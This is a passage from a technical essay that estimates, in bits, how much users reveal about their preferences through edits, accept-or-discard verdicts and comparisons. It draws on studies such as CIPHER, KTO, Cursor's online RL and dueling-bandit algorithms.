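| Program with the true preferences | 33 | 9 |

CIPHER cut the editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. By round 20, after roughly four abstracts and only a handful of edits, it had written a model of the user in plain English, noting that they liked concise, conversational summaries with bullet points and emojis.

These edits can also take far more bits to encode than they reveal about the user. At 3 bits a token, a 241-token edit takes over 700 bits. But the hidden preference for Wikipedia pages is five words long, and five words from a vocabulary of a thousand take about 50 bits. The user's edits can't reveal more than that about the preference, however many summaries they edit. Real people presumably have longer lists of preferences, but their edits are limited in the same way.

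A smaller edit doesn't show that the program has a more accurate account of the person's preferences, either. Gao and colleagues checked whether each inferred preference was closer to the true one than to those for other document types. The version of CIPHER with the smallest email edits passed this test 36% of the time, the lowest rate of the four versions. Guessing would pass 25% of the time. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, gave programs different subsets of a user's true preferences. On their own benchmark, the correlation between edit distance and how well a program's preferences matched the true ones was only −0.11. Even programs with identical preferences produced texts that differed widely in edit distance.

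PROSE replaces the edit with a text that the user writes without seeing the program's draft. It revises its description of the user until its own text resembles hers, then checks each part of the description against her earlier texts. It did 33% better than CIPHER. One of several reasons for dropping edits is that leaving a draft unedited only signals acceptance, and doesn't show whether the draft met all of the user's preferences or only 65% of them.

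Misra and colleagues take a different approach and get more out of each edit. The edited version is an example to copy, it is also the winner of a comparison with the draft, and the size of the change is a cost. They simulated strong editors, who applied all their preferences each time, and weak editors, who applied a few. They trained a model on 20,000 edited summaries from one kind of editor, then had a strong editor correct its work. The figures are edit distances divided by the length of the draft:

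| What the model learned from the edits | Trained on strong editors | Trained on weak editors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| To copy the edited versions | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| To prefer the edited version to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Copying a weak editor was almost useless, and learning from the comparisons alone helped little or did harm, but a model that did both needed far less correction. Emails were an exception, where the combination was no better than the comparisons alone. An auditor who measures what one learning method gets from a set of edits may therefore greatly underestimate the information in them, which is a good reason to rely on the price.

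### When people don't bother

All of these editors were programs, and people's editing looks different. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had people adapt ten machine-written summaries each for children or for busy managers. They took 28 minutes on average, nearly three minutes per summary. Of the 64 who finished, the researchers dropped 18 for taking less than five minutes and another 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, on the assumption that it always needed work. If that assumption was right, a quarter of those who finished accepted a flawed text.

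Only one of the two learning methods reduced editing over the ten rounds, and just eight people had used it. They mostly cut sentences and did little or no rewriting, which Gröner and Chiou suspect was due to fatigue. Texts edited for children averaged 88 tokens when people edited them and 157 when GPT-4o did. People's ratings of the summaries correlated only weakly, at about 0.3, with how much they changed them. So the simulated results probably overstate how much real edits reveal, and how quickly.

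The quality of people's edits can also fall as they tire. In Shahriari and colleagues' study, 136 people had half an hour to check up to 100 video descriptions, half of which contained errors. Some answered yes or no, some marked the wrong words, some replaced them and some could rewrite the whole sentence. Yes-or-no answers were the fastest, and replacing words and rewriting sentences took the longest. Rewriting gave the best feedback for the first three quarters of the session. In the last quarter, the people who rewrote sentences sped up, and their feedback became worse than that of people who marked or replaced words.

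A person who weighs the trouble of an edit against its benefit leaves small flaws alone. If fixing a specification takes three minutes, an unedited one shows only that its flaws weren't worth three minutes to her. Suppose every draft has flaws that lower its value to her by $c$, and she never fixes them. In the coactive formula, the slack is then $\alpha c$ in each round, and the first term of the bound equals $c$ however many rounds there are, so the learner may go on making those flaws forever. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (2014) studies algorithms that try to keep the expert's total effort low.

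Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues argue that a draft unduly influences the user's writing, so an edited text is partly the program's work. An edit therefore reveals less about the user than a text of the same length written from scratch.

People can reveal a lot through edits even if they edit reluctantly. In a small test by Gao and colleagues, three people left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unedited. If the engineer does the same with her specifications and each edit takes 76 bits to encode, she reveals up to 31 bits per specification. With only an accept-or-discard button and the same 60% acceptance rate, she would reveal at most 1.6 bits per delivered specification.

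The firm can avoid most of this and still let her edit. She can correct the specification and send it straight to the workshop, while the solver receives only an acceptance. If the load was wrong, someone can correct it in the job description, which gives the solver the fact about the pump without her wording or her extra 2 mm of steel. But the solver would then repeat the same flaws, and she would spend three minutes fixing them each time.

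## Third step: how answers add up over a long record

If the engineer corrects drawings out of the solver's sight, the solver receives only a long run of acceptances and discards. An auditor can multiply the ceiling for one answer by the number of answers to get a ceiling for the whole record, but the same method doesn't work for information about the engineer's goals. In the example with the cheap and light goals, one answer carries 0.19 bits. Multiplying would give 1.9 bits for ten answers, but the choice between the two goals contains only 1 bit.

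To keep the sums simple, suppose that the solver doesn't steer the record. The brackets reach her in an order that has nothing to do with her earlier answers, as if someone drew them at random from a finished catalogue. (A solver that picks its next drawing in the light of her last answer can learn faster.)

### The chain rule

The chain rule for mutual information splits the information in a record into one term per answer:

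$$I(G;A_1,\dots,A_n)=I(G;A_1)+I(G;A_2\mid A_1)+\dots+I(G;A_n\mid A_1,\dots,A_{n-1}).$$

The formula leaves out the drawings because the solver already has them all. Each term is the information an answer adds once the solver has all the earlier answers. The rule is exact and needs no response model. *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms* (2018) applies it to training to bound how much a finished model can reveal about its training data. It gives each training step its own term, bounds that term using the step's size and noise, and adds up the bounds.

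If earlier answers help predict the next one only through what they reveal about the engineer's goals, no answer can add more information than it would provide alone. Most add less, because the record already contains part of what they reveal. In the two-goal example, five answers on bracket A and five on bracket B together provide 0.84 bits, less than half of the 1.9 bits that multiplying gives.

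Multiplying can also give too low a figure. When the solver didn't know whether the engineer was having a lenient or a strict day, one answer carried 0.09 bits about her goal. If she judges both brackets on the same day, her two answers together carry 0.24 bits, more than the 0.18 that multiplying gives. This is because each answer also reveals something about her mood, which makes the other answer easier to interpret. An auditor can avoid this error by letting $G$ stand for everything lasting about her, including her strictness. Multiplying the figure for one answer by the number of answers then gives a safe upper limit, though usually a very loose one.

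### Why growth slows down

In the simplest case, the solver has to estimate only one number, the share of brackets the engineer accepts, and it starts by treating every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

| Answers so far | Information about her acceptance rate (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.74 |
| 1,000 | 4.38 |
| 10,000 | 6.04 |

The first ten answers together add 1.23 bits of information about her acceptance rate, and the last 9,000 add only 1.66. A record of 1,000 answers has an entropy of about 726 bits on average, so more than 99% of it is chance variation that reveals nothing about that rate.

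The growth slows because the error in an estimated rate shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. Four times as many answers cut the plausible range in half, which gives one bit of information. Doubling the record therefore adds half a bit, and the total grows like $\tfrac12\log_2 n$.

A goal with more adjustable parts grows in the same way, once for each part. As Banerjee (2025), in *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth*, sets out, building on earlier work by Clarke and Barron, the information that $n$ answers carry about $d$ unknown numbers is

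$$I\approx\frac d2\log_2 n+C,$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $n$. Say that the engineer's taste in brackets consists of 20 weights, one each for price, mass, flange thickness and so on. Going from 1,000 answers to 10,000 adds $10\times\log_2 10$, or about 33 bits. The thousandth answer adds about 0.014 bits. It may still have close to a full bit of entropy, but nearly all of that is now noise.

*Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) uses the fact that the information a record gives about a person equals the total extra log loss from predicting the record without knowing that person. So by the thousandth answer, a solver that knew the engineer's 20 weights exactly would predict her next verdict only that same 0.014 bits better than one that had learned them from the record.

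### How much the first thousand answers carry

The formula gives the growth but says nothing about the starting level, because $C$ can be large. For a rough total, an auditor can borrow the exact result for answers that are numbers with bell-curve noise:

$$I=\frac d2\log_2(1+ns).$$

$s$ is how much one answer reveals about a weight, relative to how uncertain that weight was at the start. The total grows nearly in proportion to $n$ while $ns$ is small, and like $\tfrac d2\log_2 n$ once $ns$ is large.

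*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a person who answers yes or no according to the logistic model. Item features vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the squares of her weights add up to at most 1. With $d$ weights, $s$ is about $1/(4d)$, or 1/80 for 20 weights. Her tastes are fairly mild, so if she finds a bracket one standard deviation better than average, her odds of accepting it rise by a factor of at most 2.7.

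For the same kind of person, Jeon and Van Roy's theory gives a strict limit on the total, which is

$$\frac{d}{2\ln 2}\left[1+\ln\!\left(1+\frac{n}{4d}\right)\right]\text{ bits}.$$

| Answers | First answer's 0.18 bits, multiplied | Rough estimate (bits) | Upper limit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| 100 | 18 | 12 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 179 | 38 | 52 |
| 10,000 | 1,790 | 70 | 84 |

Multiplying the information in one answer by the number of answers works well for 20 answers, but the result is nearly five times too high for 1,000 and more than 25 times too high for 10,000. The total starts to grow more slowly at around 80 answers, when the record narrows down each weight about as much as the solver's starting assumptions did. If the engineer judges 20 brackets a day, she reaches that point in her first week. She reveals about 38 bits in the first ten weeks and another 32 over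 almost two more years.

Banerjee's effective dimension is the number of unknowns that would produce such a total if $C$ were zero. This engineer has 20 tastes, but her answers reveal them slowly, so her effective dimension is 7.5 after 1,000 answers and 10.5 after 10,000.

The catalogue also limits how many of an engineer's preferences her answers can reveal. If the brackets differ only in price and mass, no number of answers will reveal what she thinks of welds. Pukdee and colleagues find that learning from comparisons depends on how wide the gaps in preference are and on how well the compared pairs connect the items. If she compares steel brackets only with steel ones and aluminium only with aluminium, no record, however long, will show which metal she prefers.

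### The price of being consistent

The factor of one half comes from noise. Suppose the engineer's bar never moves, she never misjudges a bracket, and the solver knows each bracket's value exactly but not where her bar lies. After 1,000 random brackets, the gap between the best one she discarded and the worst one she accepted is about a thousandth of the scale. Her answers then give 9.4 bits about the bar, compared with 4.4 in the acceptance-rate example, and making the record ten times longer adds 3.3 bits instead of 1.7.

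Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, find a matching pattern for rankings. In their model, a person repeatedly ranks the same items, with fresh noise each time, and a learner tries to recover the correct order, except perhaps between items whose values differ by less than $\varepsilon$. The number of rankings the learner needs grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes about four times as many. As the noise vanishes, the number falls to at most about $1/\varepsilon$, and halving $\varepsilon$ takes only twice as many.

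Their method splits each ranking into pairs, which produces many data points, but the pairs are not independent. Ranking four brackets settles six pairs, yet there are only 24 possible orders, so the ranking can carry at most 4.6 bits.

Alovisetti and colleagues also prove that learning the order is harder when the person names only the winner each time, and that the difficulty depends on how rarely the least successful item wins. An item that hardly ever wins barely appears in the record.

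### When the total keeps growing

The slow growth depends on fixed goals that a fixed number of weights can describe.

If the firm's goals change completely every quarter and the engineer gives 1,000 answers a quarter, each quarter adds about 38 bits, for a total of about 150 over the year. The same 4,000 answers would give about 57 bits if the goals stayed fixed. When goals drift more slowly, the total still grows linearly in the long run, but at a lower rate.

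Most of those 150 bits are about goals she no longer has. At the end of any quarter, the solver has only about 38 bits about her current goals. The 38 bits matter more to an auditor worried that the solver could manipulate her next week, while the 150 matter more to one worried about a profile that shows how she reacts when priorities change.

The fast early growth also restarts with each new kind of task. Suppose the engineer gives her 1,000 answers on five kinds of part, with 200 answers and a separate set of 20 weights for each. The total comes to about 90 bits instead of 38. Banerjee proves that the information adds up in full when each set of weights and its answers are independent of the others. The engineer's weights probably aren't independent, since someone who likes spare strength in a bracket is likely to want it in a railing too, so the real total would lie between the two figures.

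Some people have tastes that no short list can describe. Banerjee studies models with infinitely many unknowns, each with a weaker effect on the data than the last, so a longer record reveals more of them. If the strength of the $j$-th taste falls as $1/j^2$, the total information grows with the square root of the number of answers, so ten times as many answers roughly triple it instead of adding a fixed amount. If the strengths fall exponentially, growth stays close to logarithmic.

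Which of these fits an engineer is an empirical question, and an auditor can easily get it wrong by fitting a model with 20 weights and watching its predictions stop improving. If the model is wrong, its predictions level off at its best approximation of the engineer, however long the record, even though there may be much more to learn about her. A solver with a richer model could keep learning.

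### Many people, one solver

So far the record has come from one person. A solver that serves 500 engineers receives 10,000 answers if each engineer judges 20 brackets. It can arrange the answers in a table with a row for each engineer and a column for each bracket. Most cells are empty because each engineer has judged only a few of the brackets in the catalogue. Statisticians call the problem of filling in such a table from scattered yes-or-no answers one-bit matrix completion.

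The engineers' weights can be estimated only if their tastes have something in common. The usual assumption is that everyone's tastes are mixtures of a few shared patterns. Without it, 500 engineers with 20 weights each have 10,000 unknown weights, and 10,000 answers provide only one per unknown. If everyone mixes the same three patterns, say caution, thrift and a liking for light parts, each pattern takes 20 numbers to describe and each engineer takes three. That makes 1,560 unknowns, with more than six answers for each.

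Pooling complicates the auditor's figures. For example, if one engineer has given 20 answers, we can measure the solver's remaining uncertainty about her tastes by the squared error of its best guess.

| | Solver that learns each engineer separately | Solver that already knows the three patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown numbers about her | 20 | 3 |
| Information in her 20 answers (bits) | 3.2 | 2.1 |
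| Squared error that remains | 80% | 38% |

The pooling solver starts with what her colleagues' answers show about engineers, so it has less left to learn from her own answers. It gets less information from her but ends up with a more accurate picture of her. An auditor who counted only the bits in each person's own record would report that pooling had narrowed the channel.

The shared patterns are a human model even if they contain nothing about any particular engineer. They apply to a new colleague before she has accepted or discarded anything, and deleting one engineer's answers barely changes them. A firm that wants to avoid them has to keep the engineers' records separate and give each engineer a separate copy of the solver.

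### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels

Language models are the best-documented systems that learn from large numbers of accept-or-discard labels, though developers have mostly trained them on comparisons. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that needs only single answers labeled "desirable" or "undesirable".

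KTO gives each answer a reward, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. Training pushes the rewards of desirable answers above a reference point and those of undesirable answers below it. The reference point is the average reward of the model's own outputs, and it works like the engineer's bar. The idea of a reference point comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to such a point. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that for a simple yes-or-no classifier, KTO becomes a variant of logistic regression, the standard way to fit the logistic response model.

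Ethayarajh and colleagues made their labels by splitting each comparison, calling the winner desirable and the loser undesirable, so $n$ pairs became $2n$ labels. In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the pairs and on the labels, and tested it on standard benchmarks. In the run listed as "KTO, half the labels", they kept only one answer from each pair.

| Percentage correct | Before either method | DPO | KTO | KTO, half the labels |
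|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| General knowledge | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| Programming | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |

They also compared the methods on models from about 1 to 30 billion parameters, with GPT-4 judging the answers. KTO did about as well as DPO when both followed a round of ordinary fine-tuning. Without that round, KTO was significantly better on two of the three Llama models and no different on the smaller Pythia family.

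A program computed these labels from the comparisons, so by the data processing inequality they carry no extra information, and KTO's lead must come from how it learns. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO handles noisy and contradictory feedback better, and they expect DPO to do better on clean data. The result is therefore only weak evidence about whether a person reveals more by accepting or by comparing, but it does show that KTO can train a good model without using which outputs were compared with each other.

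The runs with fewer labels bear more directly on how information accumulates. On the mathematics problems, half the labels gave about three quarters of the improvement. In another experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues removed 72% of the data by keeping one answer per prompt. The model's answers then beat the reference answers 63% of the time instead of 65%, a difference within the margin of error, while the model trained with DPO on the full set of pairs won 60% of the time. Slow growth in information would produce diminishing returns like these, but they are weak evidence for it, because test scores don't measure bits and can level off for other reasons, and two or three points are too few to show the shape of a curve.

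KTO also leaves some of the information in its labels unused, because an output affects training less the further its reward lies from the reference point, in either direction. This loses little information when the model already predicts the label well. But KTO also gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model. Some of these are mistakes, but the rest are surprising labels that carry the most bits, and an auditor who judged a record by what KTO learned from it would miss them.

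The split labels were made from comparisons, so they contain none of the information about strictness that real verdicts would carry. They also come from many people. When labels conflict, KTO's default settings favour what the majority prefers, so the trained model reflects the group much more than any one member. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that users' preferences also change with the models they use, which would be one source of drift in a record.

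Later papers have repeated the claim, but that does not replicate it. *SLIME* (2026) states in its review of earlier methods that KTO matches or exceeds DPO even without pairs. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies single labels to a different type of language model and recommends them where feedback is scarce or lopsided. The most useful test for an auditor would collect real verdicts and comparisons from the same people, then train models on growing amounts of each.

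### Accepted and rejected code

The company Cursor collects real verdicts from programmers through its code editor. The editor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and displays its guess, which the programmer can accept by pressing the tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains Tab on acceptances and rejections. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. If every request led to a suggestion, the verdicts would carry at most about 400 million bits, or 50 megabytes, a day. The actual figure is lower because Tab often shows nothing.

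In Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion scores $0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$ on average, so the model does best by showing suggestions only when $p$ is above 25%. Cursor releases a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours and collects users' accepts and rejections of its suggestions. Each version affects which suggestions people see, so the record depends partly on the model's own behavior.

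Compared with its predecessor, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. These figures suggest that the acceptance rate rose mostly because the model stopped showing suggestions that people would have rejected. Jain presumes that the model has learned an internal estimate of the chance that a user will accept. If so, accept-or-reject answers were enough to produce a small human model, in the sense used here.

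An older design shows how few bits such an estimate can need. According to Jain, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, filtered its suggestions with a logistic regression on 11 features, including whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Thakkar didn't know what signal GitHub had trained it on, but Jain's best guess is acceptance. If each feature had a single weight, ten times as many answers would add about 18 bits to the estimate, and going from a million answers to a billion would add about 55. A model this small couldn't use the remaining information in a billion answers, though a larger one could use more of it.

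GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company first optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, and found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Collecting more acceptances could not have fixed this, because a click doesn't show how useful the suggestion was. GitHub fixed it by also counting the characters that programmers accept and then keep, which is partly an edit signal. Its newer model raised the acceptance rate by 12% and the number of accepted-and-kept characters by 20%.

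Cursor has since used a similar method on Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours that turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards. They say the training signal is noisy and large batches are needed to see progress, as one would expect if each response reveals very little. In a test against the previous version, the new model's edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

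The team also found that a model can learn from what is left out of a record. They originally threw out examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, such as a malformed request to read a file. Because those failures never earned a negative reward, training favoured invalid commands on tasks that Composer was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. A restricted solver whose developers drop awkward cases from the log could pick up a similar habit without any extra bits from the engineer.

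All of these companies pool answers from very many people, and none reports how much a system learned about one person. Their results are therefore better evidence about the shared patterns than about a single engineer's 20 weights. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations and kinds of work. An organization gives far fewer answers than the whole user base, but if its people have similar tastes, a few patterns will describe them well, and the system will need only a handful of verdicts to learn where each new employee fits.

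## When the solver chooses what to show

The bracket designer picks the next drawing and can use the engineer's earlier answers to choose it. This choice affects how much the next answer reveals. In twenty questions, for example, starting with "is it alive?" usually narrows the possibilities more than starting with "is it a teapot?", although both questions have only two possible answers.

Suppose the engineer accepts any flange that is at least as thick as some minimum, and the solver assigns equal probability to 1,000 possible minimums from 0.01 mm to 10 mm. Identifying hers takes 9.97 bits. The solver first shows her a 5 mm flange. If she accepts it, her minimum is 5 mm or less, and the solver shows 2.5 mm next. If she discards it, the solver shows 7.5 mm. Each answer halves the list, so ten answers are enough. When brackets arrived in random order, 1,000 perfectly consistent answers gave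 9.4 bits about her bar.

Most goals don't lie along a line like this, but the method still works. For every bracket it could show, the solver adds up the probabilities of all the goals under which she would accept it, then shows the bracket whose total is closest to one half. This is called generalised binary search. To be fast, it needs a catalogue with brackets whose totals are near one half. If every bracket suited exactly one of 1,000 goals, each discard would rule out only one goal, and the search would take about 500 answers on average.

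### When some answers are wrong

If the engineer gets one answer in five wrong, the solver can't rule out goals based on her answers, because one mistake would eliminate the true goal. It can adjust the goals' probabilities instead. After she accepts the 5 mm flange, it assigns 80% probability to minimum thicknesses up to 5 mm and 20% to larger ones. Half the probability now lies below 3.12 mm, so the solver shows her that thickness next. If a later answer contradicts the first, the search can move back toward thicker flanges.

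Each answer now carries $1-H(0.2)=0.28$ bits, so finding one goal among 1,000 takes about 36 answers on average, and somewhat more if the solver has to be nearly certain. No method can do much better, and good ones come close to this limit. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, cites a method by Ben-Or and Hassidim for which the ratio of answers needed to the minimum possible approaches 1 as the list of goals grows.

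The figure of 36 assumes that she makes mistakes equally often on every bracket. Under the logistic model she is least reliable about brackets near her bar, and those are the ones the search ends up showing her. Say that her odds of accepting a flange rise by a factor of 2.7 for each extra half millimetre. The number of answers it takes to locate her minimum to about 0.01 mm then depends heavily on where her mistakes come from:

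| Her mistakes | Random flanges | Flanges the solver chooses |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1,000 | 10 |
| One answer in five, on any flange | a few thousand | about 36 |
| Mostly on flanges near her bar | about 50,000 | about 10,000 |

When the solver chooses what to show, an engineer's record of accepting and discarding outputs reveals her threshold about a hundred times as efficiently if she is perfectly consistent, but only about five times as efficiently if she wavers on outputs near that threshold. People who know exactly what they want therefore have the most to lose from such a solver.

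### An even chance of acceptance

If she makes mistakes at the same rate $e$ on every bracket and the solver predicts she will accept the next one with probability $q$, her answer carries $H(q)-H(e)$ bits about her goals. This is highest when $q$ is one half. A solver that tries only to please her on each job would instead show her the 10 mm flange. She accepts that flange whatever her minimum is, so her answer would reveal nothing about her goals.

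Between these extremes, the solver can get more acceptances by identifying the goal more slowly. The table assumes perfect answers, 1,000 possible goals, and a catalogue in which the solver can always find a bracket with the stated chance of being accepted.

| Chance that she accepts | Bits per answer | Answers needed | Discards along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 21 | 2 |
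| 99% | 0.08 | 123 | 1 |

The even chance has to come from the solver's uncertainty about her goal, not from her own indecision. If she would accept a bracket half the time under every goal on the list, her answer is unpredictable but carries no information about her goal.

Steering adds little to a long, noisy record, as the example of the engineer with 20 mild tastes shows. Suppose the solver picks brackets twice as far from average as random ones on every feature, and balances good features against bad so that she still has an even chance of accepting each bracket. Each early answer then reveals about four times as much about a weight. By the rough estimate used for random brackets, the total after 1,000 answers rises from 38 bits to about 57. After that, both totals grow at the same logarithmic rate, and steering never adds more than 20 bits, or one bit per weight.

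### What an answer is worth

Bits count everything the solver learns about her goals, whether or not it has any use for it. People who work on preference elicitation, the study of how to find out what someone wants by asking, often choose questions by their expected value of information instead. This is the expected improvement in the solver's next decision. If $a$ runs over the possible answers, $d$ over the brackets and $r(d)$ is a bracket's value to her, it is

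$$\sum_a P(a)\,\max_d \mathrm{E}[r(d)\mid a]\;-\;\max_d \mathrm{E}[r(d)].$$

In the example with the cheap and light goals, let a bracket's value be the chance that she accepts it. Before showing her anything, the solver estimates this chance as 55% for either bracket. Suppose it shows her A, then offers A again if she accepted it and B if she didn't. The estimated chance that she accepts the second offer is 67.5%, which is 12.5 percentage points higher than if it had not shown her A first.

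If the solver had started 90% sure that she wanted cheap brackets, the same question would still have given it 0.07 bits. But even a discard would leave it 72% sure, so it would offer A whatever she said, and the question would have no value. Two discards in a row would change its offer. A solver that looks only one question ahead can therefore stop asking too early.

A question about how strict she is can also have no value, because her strictness doesn't affect which bracket suits her best. A solver that chose its questions by their value would never ask one just to measure her strictness. Her acceptances would reveal it anyway, because each one depends partly on how strict she is.

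A solver trying to maximize acceptances over the whole year benefits from probing in the first week, when a better guess will help on every later job, and from stopping once it has a good bracket. Bandit theory is the mathematics of this trade-off. The name comes from the problem of a gambler deciding which of several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", to play.

### The dueling bandit problem

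Yue and colleagues define a version in which the learner never sees a payout. It has $K$ options, and in each of $T$ rounds it picks two and sees which one wins a noisy comparison. If $b$ beats $b'$ with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon(b,b')$ and $b^*$ is the best option, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\varepsilon(b^*,b_1^{(t)})+\varepsilon(b^*,b_2^{(t)})\big],$$

where $b_1^{(t)}$ and $b_2^{(t)}$ are the two options in round $t$. A poor option is expensive to show, because the best option would beat it most of the time. Once the learner shows the best option against itself, the regret stops growing. Their example is a company search engine that has to choose one of $K$ ranking formulas. It mixes the results of two formulas in one list, and whichever formula supplied the result that the user clicks wins the duel.

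They assume that the options have a fixed order from best to worst. They also assume that if A ranks above B and B above C, A's lead over C (its win rate minus 50%) is at least as large as A's lead over B and B's lead over C, and no larger than their sum. For example, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A has to beat C between 70% and 80% of the time. The logistic model always satisfies these conditions, and in this example it gives 78%.

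Their algorithm, Interleaved Filter, works as follows for the bracket designer.

1. It picks a bracket at random as champion.
2. It shows the champion to the engineer against each remaining bracket in turn, and keeps count of who wins.
3. After $t$ duels with a given challenger, it allows a margin of error of $\sqrt{\ln(TK^2)/t}$. If the champion's share of wins is above one half by more than the margin, the challenger is out.
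4. If a challenger's share is above one half by more than the margin, it replaces the champion. The algorithm also throws out every bracket that was trailing the old champion, however narrowly, and starts its counts afresh.
5. When one bracket is left, it shows only that one for the remaining rounds.

With six brackets and 10,000 rounds, a champion that wins 70% of its duels with a challenger gets rid of it after about 320 duels. One that wins 90% needs about 80. The number of duels grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ and each costs about $\varepsilon$, so a match costs about $1/\varepsilon$. Even with 1,000 brackets the algorithm goes through only eight or nine champions on average in the worst case that Yue and colleagues analyse, since each new champion has beaten the last. They prove that the expected regret is at most a constant times

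$$\frac{K}{\varepsilon}\ln T,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the best option's lead over the second best. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

An ordinary knockout tournament can do much worse. If two mediocre brackets are almost equally good, it may use thousands of duels to find out which is better, even though the engineer would have preferred the best bracket to either one. Interleaved Filter avoids such matches and ends with a good estimate of her favourite, but only a rough estimate of how she ranks the brackets it discarded.

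### Duels from acceptances, and acceptances from duels

In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner picks one option and sees its reward. An accept button creates this problem, with a reward of 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a discard. A standard method, UCB (upper confidence bound), tracks each option's average reward, adds a bonus that is larger for options it has tried less, and picks the option with the highest sum. Its regret is at most a constant times $H\ln T$, where $H$ is the sum of $1/\Delta$ over all options but the best, and $\Delta$ is the gap between an option's average reward and the best option's.

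*Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, by Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, gives three ways to reuse cardinal bandit methods for duels under the linear model. Each treats a duel as a game between a left player and a right player.

Doubler divides time into periods, each twice as long as the last. In each period, the left player draws its bracket at random from those the right player showed in the previous period. The right player runs UCB and gets a reward of 1 when its bracket wins. Because the left player's mix is fixed within each period, the right bracket wins with a probability equal to a constant plus half its value, so UCB has an ordinary bandit problem with the gaps halved. The regret bound is $H(\ln T)^2$ up to a constant. Going from 10,000 rounds to 100,000 raises this bound by 56%, while a bound proportional to $\ln T$ would rise by 25%.

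MultiSBM removes the extra logarithm by running a separate copy of UCB for each bracket. The right bracket of one round becomes the left bracket of the next, and the left bracket's copy picks its opponent. As the choice of right bracket improves, the best bracket appears on the left more often, so its copy is updated more often. For long records the regret is of the order of $H\ln T$, as it is for UCB with direct rewards. *Dueling Bandits* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) cuts the constant in a method of this kind by almost half.

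Sparring is the simplest. Two copies of UCB each pick a bracket, and the copy whose bracket wins gets a reward of 1 while the other gets 0. Ailon and colleagues could not prove a bound on its regret, because each copy's rewards depend on what the other is learning. But it had the lowest regret in all 16 of their simulated settings, which had six options and up to 32,000 rounds.

In *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gaillard (2022) dealt with the difficulty by giving both players an algorithm that also works when rewards shift arbitrarily. They prove that the expected regret from the duels then equals the average of the two players' regrets. This gave the first regret bound with the best possible growth rate for any set of preferences in which one option beats each of the others more than half the time, even if no formula assigns values to the options.

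Conversely, a firm that has only an accept button can still run a dueling algorithm, because two acceptance answers can imitate one linear duel. Sharma and colleagues show that this yields exactly twice the regret, since each duel uses two answers. If a dueling algorithm's regret grew more slowly than direct rewards allow, the same method would turn it into a direct-reward algorithm that beat the known limit.

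The growth rates match in quite different settings:

| What the solver chooses from | Growth of regret with direct rewards | Growth of regret with duels |
|---|---|---|
| $K$ brackets with fixed values | $H\ln T$ | $H\ln T$ |
| $K$ brackets whose values can change arbitrarily | $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ | $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ |
| A continuous range of designs | $T^{(z+1)/(z+2)}$ | $T^{(z+1)/(z+2)}$, up to logarithms |

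Gajane, Urvoy and Clérot (2015) give the duel bound for changing values in *A Relative Exponential Weighing Algorithm for Adversarial Utility-based Dueling Bandits*, and Sharma and colleagues give the one for continuous designs. In the latter, $z$ describes how quickly the number of small regions needed to cover the near-best designs grows as the regions shrink. If $z$ is 1, regret grows like $T^{2/3}$.

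### Why the difference is a constant

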